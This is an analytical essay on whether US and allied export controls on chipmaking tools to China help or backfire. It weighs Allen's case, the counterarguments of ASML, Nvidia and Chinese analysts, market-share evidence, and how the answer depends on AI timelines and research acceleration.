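The tool controls have probably done both. They have helped keep Chinese factories from making advanced chips in large numbers and given Chinese toolmakers customers who used to prefer foreign machines. Which effect matters more depends largely on how soon AI could give its leading developers a lasting advantage.

### The case for the controls

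An accelerator is a single product, whereas a lithography machine makes products for many years. Suppose an advanced wafer needs 60 immersion exposures, the machine runs at half its top speed, and each wafer yields enough dies for 26 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. One machine could then do the lithography for chips equivalent to about 330,000 H100s a year. Two years of that output would match Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

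Chipmaking machines are also much harder to smuggle than accelerators, because they are large and constantly need engineers and spare parts. Smugglers can hide accelerators inside ordinary-looking servers, and The Vanguard USA reports that an American contractor recently pleaded guilty to diverting $2.5 billion worth of them to China.

Gregory Allen makes the most detailed case for the controls in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argues that China was going to replace foreign tools anyway, and that open sales would have helped it do so. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers could help Chinese customers plan and run advanced factories, and some reportedly did contract research on advanced processes for them. Chinese toolmakers could also buy American parts and hire American experts.

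Allen points to solar cells and electric cars, where China became dominant without facing export controls. Tesla trained Chinese suppliers and staff, who then went to work for its Chinese competitors. Allen claims only that selling freely to China does not keep it dependent, not that controls would have prevented China's dominance in these industries.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* attributes China's marginal role in AI chip production to the controls. It adds that better tools would have helped CXMT move towards making advanced high-bandwidth memory, the part Huawei now finds hardest to get.

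Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a prominent supporter of the controls. In September he asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would lose compute, and it had been publicly listed for two weeks when Amodei backed three export-control bills on 30 November, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

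### The case against

Toolmakers improve their machines by learning from failures in customers' factories. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to put up with those failures from a domestic supplier. If controls block ASML's sales, Chinese toolmakers gain customers and the factory experience they need to improve their machines.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made this argument in October 2026, saying that limits on immersion machines "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" it from building its own, according to The Vanguard USA. Supporters of the controls could agree, since most of them hope only for a delay. Dassen also has a lot to lose from such limits, because China's share of ASML's machine sales had just risen from 14 to 23 per cent in one quarter.

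Chinese analysts make a similar argument in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Ma Jihua concedes that the controls kept out some advanced equipment in the short term, but says they have not stopped Chinese companies from replacing foreign tools. Xiang Ligang expects Chinese lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. The newspaper has an interest in convincing Americans that new restrictions are pointless.

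Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. His argument is mainly about chips, which Nvidia wants to sell. Tool controls help Nvidia because they limit how many accelerators Huawei can make.

Independent researchers, some at Allen's own institute, have reached similar conclusions. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the controls' main effect is to speed up the adoption of Chinese equipment. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* warns that Chinese chipmakers are replacing American tools in their factories with tools from China and other countries.

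Beijing's behaviour is useful evidence here, because the government knows more about China's factories than outsiders do. In 2026 it blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect the market for Chinese chips. It could have protected Chinese toolmakers in the same way, but it let chipmakers keep buying ASML's machines and set only a partial quota for Chinese equipment. The government seems to think that fully closing the market for tools would do China more harm than good, at least for now, though it could be mistaken.

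### What China was already doing before 2022

Self-reliance in chips was official Chinese policy by 2006. According to Allen, a roadmap from September 2015 set deadlines for chipmaking tools. Chinese companies were to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips before 2020, and China was to produce immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

Aishengna started making immersion machines only in 2026, and people close to the EUV prototype expect working chips from it around 2030. Chinese lithography is therefore behind a schedule that Beijing set years before the controls. The controls don't appear to have sped up progress much, though the schedule may never have been realistic, and China might have missed it by more without them.

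The evidence on funding is less clear. The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* (2023) puts state aid to the chip industry through China's main investment fund at about $150 billion, of which only 2.7 per cent, or some $4 billion, went directly to toolmakers. Most of the rest went to chipmakers, who kept importing their equipment. Allen, however, cites large grants to particular toolmakers, such as $1.3 billion in state support for NAURA in 2021. Both can be true, because Beijing was funding a tool industry whose products its own chipmakers mostly avoided.

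Fear of American controls had begun to change this before 2022. In April 2018, Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American chips. The next year, the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working full time to remove American technology from its production. Allen stresses that no significant controls applied to YMTC then. But the company was reacting to controls it expected, so the example fits his opponents' argument at least as well as his own.

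### What changed afterwards

Business at foreign toolmakers in China slowed sharply in October 2022. Managers at one company told staff to relax for a couple of months, according to an employee quoted by Deccan Herald. Sales then boomed because Chinese chipmakers rushed to stockpile machines before the rules got stricter (Fortune, 2025). According to CSIS figures, the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. Foreign companies were therefore still selling a great deal in whatever protected market the controls were creating.

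Allen also found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers had grown extremely fast since 2015, though the percentage growth slowed somewhat after 2021. He suggests that the 2022 rules made foreign help harder to get, or that stockpiling foreign tools took business from Chinese toolmakers for a while. Growth may also have slowed because spending was already higher. A company that raises its spending from 10 to 20 grows it by 100 per cent, while one that goes from 20 to 35 grows it by only 75 per cent, despite adding more. The data also leave out SMEE and Huawei's tool subsidiaries, which don't publish such figures. This is a serious omission because Huawei had more reason than almost anyone to respond to the controls.

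Opponents of the controls have better evidence in the market-share figures, most of which came out after Allen wrote. He put Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China at 9.6 per cent in 2023, and cited an outside estimate of 15 per cent. China's industry association puts it at 35 per cent in 2025. If that figure is right, their share has grown more in a few years under the controls than it did during the preceding decades of targets.

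Stockpiling explains part of that rise. If Chinese toolmakers sell 15 units and foreigners sell 35, the Chinese share is 30 per cent. If foreign sales then fall to 28 because the warehouses are full, the Chinese share rises to 35 per cent even though Chinese toolmakers still sell 15 units. But the jump from 2023 is too large for stockpiling to explain most of it.

The gains were also uneven, and lithography is still the main bottleneck, as a TrendForce analyst told Electronics360. EUV has been off limits longer than any other tool, so if controls alone produced substitutes, China should have progressed fastest there. A Bernstein review that Allen cites found that progress depended on how difficult each segment was rather than how strict the controls were.

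### What would a fair comparison look like?

A comparison of China before and after 2022 can't isolate the effect of the tool controls. The October 2022 rules that imposed them also cut China off from Nvidia's best chips, which sent customers to Huawei and gave SMIC a reason to expand. ChatGPT came out the following month, and demand for AI chips rose sharply worldwide.

Comparing restricted chipmakers with similar unrestricted ones, as economists often do with such problems, works badly here. An unrestricted chipmaker may expect to be blacklisted next year and already act like a restricted one, as YMTC did before it was restricted. The comparison would then understate the controls' effect.

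ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses an explicit model to estimate what a complete break with China would cost American chip companies. It starts from the industry's position in 2024, removes the Chinese market entirely, and calculates the lost revenue, research spending and jobs. It doesn't estimate how quickly China would have developed its own tools without the controls, and there seems to be no convincing public estimate of that.

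A fair counterfactual without the controls must change several things at once. SMIC would have EUV machines and ASML's engineers to maintain them. Chinese toolmakers would have fewer customers at home, but they could buy American parts and advice. Beijing would still be subsidising the toolmakers, as it did before 2018.

Invented numbers can illustrate what each side gains and loses. Suppose that with open sales, China could make 100 units of advanced chips a year from 2023 and would have good tools of its own in 2042. With the controls, it makes 40 a year until it has its own tools in 2037, and 100 a year from then on. The controls reduce its output by 840 units over 14 years, but make it safe from a cut-off five years sooner. With open sales, it would also have made 100 units a year during those five years, unless Washington had stopped selling.

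So the loss of leverage matters mainly if the United States would have used it later, for example in a war, or could have deterred a war by threatening to use it. Otherwise, keeping the leverage is not worth 840 units of chips. There is also a commercial loss if Chinese toolmakers grow strong enough to take customers abroad. Open sales would not necessarily prevent this, because China did the same in solar equipment without any controls.

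Allen compares selling China chipmaking tools to selling it nuclear submarines, which he argues China would copy while still funding its own shipyards. He is surely right about submarines, but a navy follows the government's orders, whereas Chinese chipmakers bought ASML's machines for years while officials urged them to buy Chinese. His comparison obscures the fact that open sales did hold back demand for Chinese tools.

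### Tool controls compared with chip controls

| | Tool controls | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Time until they reduce compute | years for new machines, months for parts and repairs | months |
| Main leaks | stockpiling, tools bought for ordinary chips, foreign parts and servicing | smuggling, renting abroad, orders through proxy companies |
| How long a leak matters | as long as the machine runs, often over a decade | until newer chips make the old ones uneconomic |
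| Chinese companies that gain customers | toolmakers such as NAURA and Aishengna | chip designers, above all Huawei |

The figure of 330,000 H100s per machine is an average, so it can overstate the effect of tool controls, which depends on how much each additional machine would add. China may already own several times as many ASML machines as Huawei would need even at an optimistic level of production in 2030. Ten more would add little if Huawei is short of memory chips or SMIC's yields are poor.

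The MATCH Act's ban on new immersion machines would have little effect on China's AI chip output for several years. Limits on servicing could matter much sooner, because they affect the machines China already owns. They would also give Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to train their own repair engineers and make spare parts.

Allen argues that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. He thinks China has already decided to replace foreign tools, so the United States may as well make that as slow and expensive as it can. He is probably right that Beijing won't change its mind. But Dassen's warning is most convincing for lithography, where chipmakers still buy from ASML when they can and their demand for Chinese machines has plenty of room to grow.

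Selling China chips while banning tools makes sense if the aim is to keep China dependent, because Nvidia's sales take customers from Huawei while the tool ban stops Huawei from catching up. It makes much less sense if the aim is to limit what Chinese laboratories can do in the next two years, since every H200 adds compute immediately. Beijing has in any case undermined the first aim by keeping the H200 out.

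The reverse policy, banning chips but selling tools, is harder to defend on either ground because it gives Huawei a captive market and SMIC the equipment to supply it. This is close to what happened in 2024, when foreign toolmakers sold China all but their most advanced equipment while Nvidia could not sell its best accelerators there.

### Why the time horizon matters

Rhodium Group traces the dispute to a disagreement about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In its full form, models would design their successors without human help. Anthropic and its allies think the first country to achieve this could gain a decisive lead, perhaps within months. Huang's side sees it as another step in ordinary technical progress.

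Suppose that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones and that AI then doubles the speed of research at the American laboratories. If the Chinese models stay seven months behind, the gap in ability grows to 14 months of progress at the original speed. If the speed doubles again, the gap grows to 28 months of progress. The same delay can therefore matter much more when research is faster. But the gap would last only if Chinese laboratories could not copy the American results, and they have been good at copying.

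Amodei adds a safety argument, which is that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining a new model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China.

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to be comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, the argument can be used to justify tighter controls however large the gap is. ChinaTalk also doubts that slowing down is so dangerous, because a slower leader leaves its followers with less to learn from. But this reasoning assumes that China is short of chips, so it is a weak argument for lifting the controls.

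If full self-improvement arrives by 2028, a new ban on tool sales would come too late to do much. The House version of the MATCH Act would give allies until August 2027 or later, and a factory blocked by the ban would not have produced chips by 2028 even without it. Limits on selling finished chips, renting chips and servicing tools could still make a difference, as could the 2019 EUV ban, which has had years to take effect. Anthropic's urgency therefore supports chip controls more than new tool controls.

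Tool controls help the United States most if the decisive period is the early to mid-2030s. By then, China would have fewer chips because of the machines it can't buy today, and it would probably still lack good replacements for those machines. If progress is gradual and the competition runs into the 2040s, China's own tools may well be ready, and the opponents' worry about a strong, independent Chinese industry matters more.

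Even in the short term, the controls would not stop China from training large models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about 29,000 of them, less than 1 per cent of China's compute, could do that many in 100 days. An automated laboratory would need far more compute to run thousands of AI researchers and their experiments, so having fewer chips would reduce how many of each it could run.

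### Is AI research speeding up?

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well 13 of its models predict text before post-training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40 per cent, and a model OpenAI used in 2026 scored about 0.76, or 47 per cent.

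METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This looks like strong support for Anthropic's view, but the slow period may be the unusual part. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that pretraining strength hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A catch-up of this kind would not continue for long.

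OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives AI only a minor role in the acceleration. A footnote attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has made meaningful design contributions to the newest models. The main text suggests that an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. That forecast is important, but the curve does not yet show the effect of such advances.

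The data are also limited to one company, less than a year of fast progress, and a small test set taken from OpenAI's own code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to ITHome. Progress could therefore have been quick in the years when the curve was nearly flat.

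METR's separate study of Anthropic bears more directly on self-improvement. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports METR's estimate that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

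Neither study shows that a leader's advantage would last, because neither measures the followers. DeepSeek's rapid gains in efficiency during 2026 suggest that pretraining may be speeding up in China too. The OpenAI record does give supporters of the controls one argument that doesn't depend on self-improvement. If investment in compute caused much of the acceleration, a country with few chips will struggle to repeat it.

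### What the controls cost

After Washington restricted 24 more types of tool in December 2024, China retaliated by moving to ban exports of several critical minerals to the United States, Feng reported in the South China Morning Post. Analysts thought it might also restrict chemicals and investigate American companies. Mineral bans have the same weakness as tool controls, since they encourage the other side to find new suppliers. But they can hurt within months, while American tool controls take years to work, and a president facing shortages at home may give up the controls first. Trump has already suspended one rule for a trade truce.

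Allies bear much of the cost of the tool controls and have little say in them. But ASML would keep some of its Chinese sales under the MATCH Act, and it could sell some of the machines barred from China elsewhere. In July 2024 Dassen told investors that ASML's sales depend on global demand for wafers, not on which country makes them. Some customers are already interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030. ASML would lose less than Dassen's warnings about the bill might suggest, although the Dutch government objects over sovereignty as much as sales.

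The clearest measured harm to the United States is that toolmakers have moved production abroad. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers' equipment sales in China were 1.6 times American exports of such equipment to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. The 2024 ratio means that roughly two-thirds of the equipment came from factories outside the United States. Companies had found that some of the rules covered only what they shipped from the United States. Chinese customers have since asked toolmakers to keep American citizens out of their supply chains.

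Lost sales could also mean less money for research, which is the main concern in *The Double-Edged Sword* and in ITIF's model. Up to 2024 this was mostly a concern about the future, because stockpiling kept sales to China high. Sales fall later, when chipmakers have the machines they need and Chinese toolmakers are competing for the next order.
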